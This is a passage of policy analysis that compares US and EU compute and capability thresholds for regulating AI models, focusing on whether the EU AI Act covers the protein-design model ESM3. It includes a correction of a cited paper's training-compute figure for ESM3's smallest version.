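| What decides | Operations used in training | Result of a cyber test |
| Earliest use | Before training | Once there is a model to test |
| Who can work it out | The developer | Officials with access to the classified test |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports | Voluntary cooperation |
| Dangers considered | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and others | Cyberattacks |

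A test of ability avoids the main criticism of compute thresholds because it measures something the government is worried about. It would cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that is poor at it. It also wouldn't go out of date when developers learned to train the same ability with less compute.

The drawback is that officials cannot apply the test until a model exists. The threshold is also secret, so a company cannot check its own model against it. Latham & Watkins advises developers to ask the government and warns that the threshold may never become public.

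They also predict that the federal definition will not cover many more models than the 10^26 laws do, because the administration prefers light regulation. This is a reasonable guess about policy, but the test does not guarantee it. If cyber skill spreads to cheaper models, a definition based on a fixed test result would cover more of them each year.

Biological models will almost certainly fall outside the order, because a model that designs proteins cannot find flaws in software. Biden's order had treated help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks as two examples of the same kind of danger, but the 2026 test covers only help with cyberattacks.

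### 10^23 in the European Union

The number 10^23 also appears in European guidance, where it has nearly the opposite effect. The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "general-purpose" models, and in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on which models qualify. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) quotes the test, under which a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

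Executive Order 14110 applied its threshold of 10^23 training operations to biological models but not to language models. The European Commission uses the same number for language models, and Qureshi and colleagues read its rule as excluding biological models.

| Model | Training operations | Above the US biological trigger | Meets the EU test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | No, trained on text | Yes |
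| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | Yes | No, generates proteins |
| ESM3 (98 billion parameters) | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes, unless its data is too mixed | No, generates proteins |
| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes | No, generates DNA |

The two numbers also have different purposes. Biden's was meant to flag a suspected danger, while the Commission's indicates that a model is versatile, without implying that it is dangerous. The EU's strict safety duties apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a status that models receive automatically above 10^25 operations.

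Under the AI Act, the Commission can give a general-purpose model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations systemic-risk status if its abilities or impact are great enough. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision, including the type of input and output, and gives biological sequences as an example. EU legislators evidently considered models like ESM3 possible sources of systemic risk, but they set no numerical threshold for them, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model qualifies.

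### Whether the AI Act covers ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues think the mention of biological sequences currently has almost no effect. A model must count as general-purpose before the Commission can find that it poses a systemic risk, and ESM3 does not appear to meet that requirement.

The Act requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it does not specify whether many tasks within one science are enough. ESM3 can predict a protein's structure, describe its function and design new proteins. An explanatory passage in the Act also suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, fits that description.

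The Commission's guidelines are much less favourable to including ESM3. The Commission chose language as a sign of generality because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and wrote that no other type of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the definition include those for playing chess and for modelling weather or physical systems. ESM3 neither takes in nor produces ordinary language, so Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not "meaningfully" regulate it.

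The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The conclusion is therefore a well-supported prediction of how officials would treat ESM3, but a court could decide otherwise.

Part of the argument rests on a wrong number. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, and give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations. That figure belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. For the small one, the rule of thumb gives:

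6 × 1.4 × 10^9 parameters × 7.71 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

This is about a fifteenth of 10^23. To reach that level, the small model would have had to process 12 trillion tokens, fifteen times the size of its dataset. The version that anyone can download therefore probably meets neither condition of the European test, and dropping the language condition would not be enough to bring it under the rules. The correction does not change their conclusion about the current rules. It also applies to Biden's order, whose biological trigger covered the large ESM3, which its developer keeps behind a controlled interface with safety filters, but probably not the small one.

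Qureshi and colleagues also argue that ESM3 should be covered. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. An attacker has to succeed at every step, so small improvements multiply. If each step had a 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising four of the steps to 75% would increase this to 4%, five times as high.

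The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured the improvements that go into it. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and come from ESM3's documentation, not from experiments. Other researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk. The chain also includes getting materials, working in a laboratory and avoiding detection as simple steps, but these may be the hardest part, and a protein model helps little with them.

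They suggest several ways to bring such models under the Act. The quickest is for the Commission to interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and then name ESM3 as a systemic risk. The Commission could also revise its guidelines, either by removing the language condition or by counting models that perform many tasks within one field. Amending the Act would take much longer but would be the most durable solution, because legislators could let the Commission act on a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

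Outside the Act, the EU could add biological AI models to its list of goods that need permission for export, which already includes some biotechnology equipment. Export controls would not address misuse within the EU, and they would be hard to apply to a model like the small version of ESM3, which people around the world have already been able to download.
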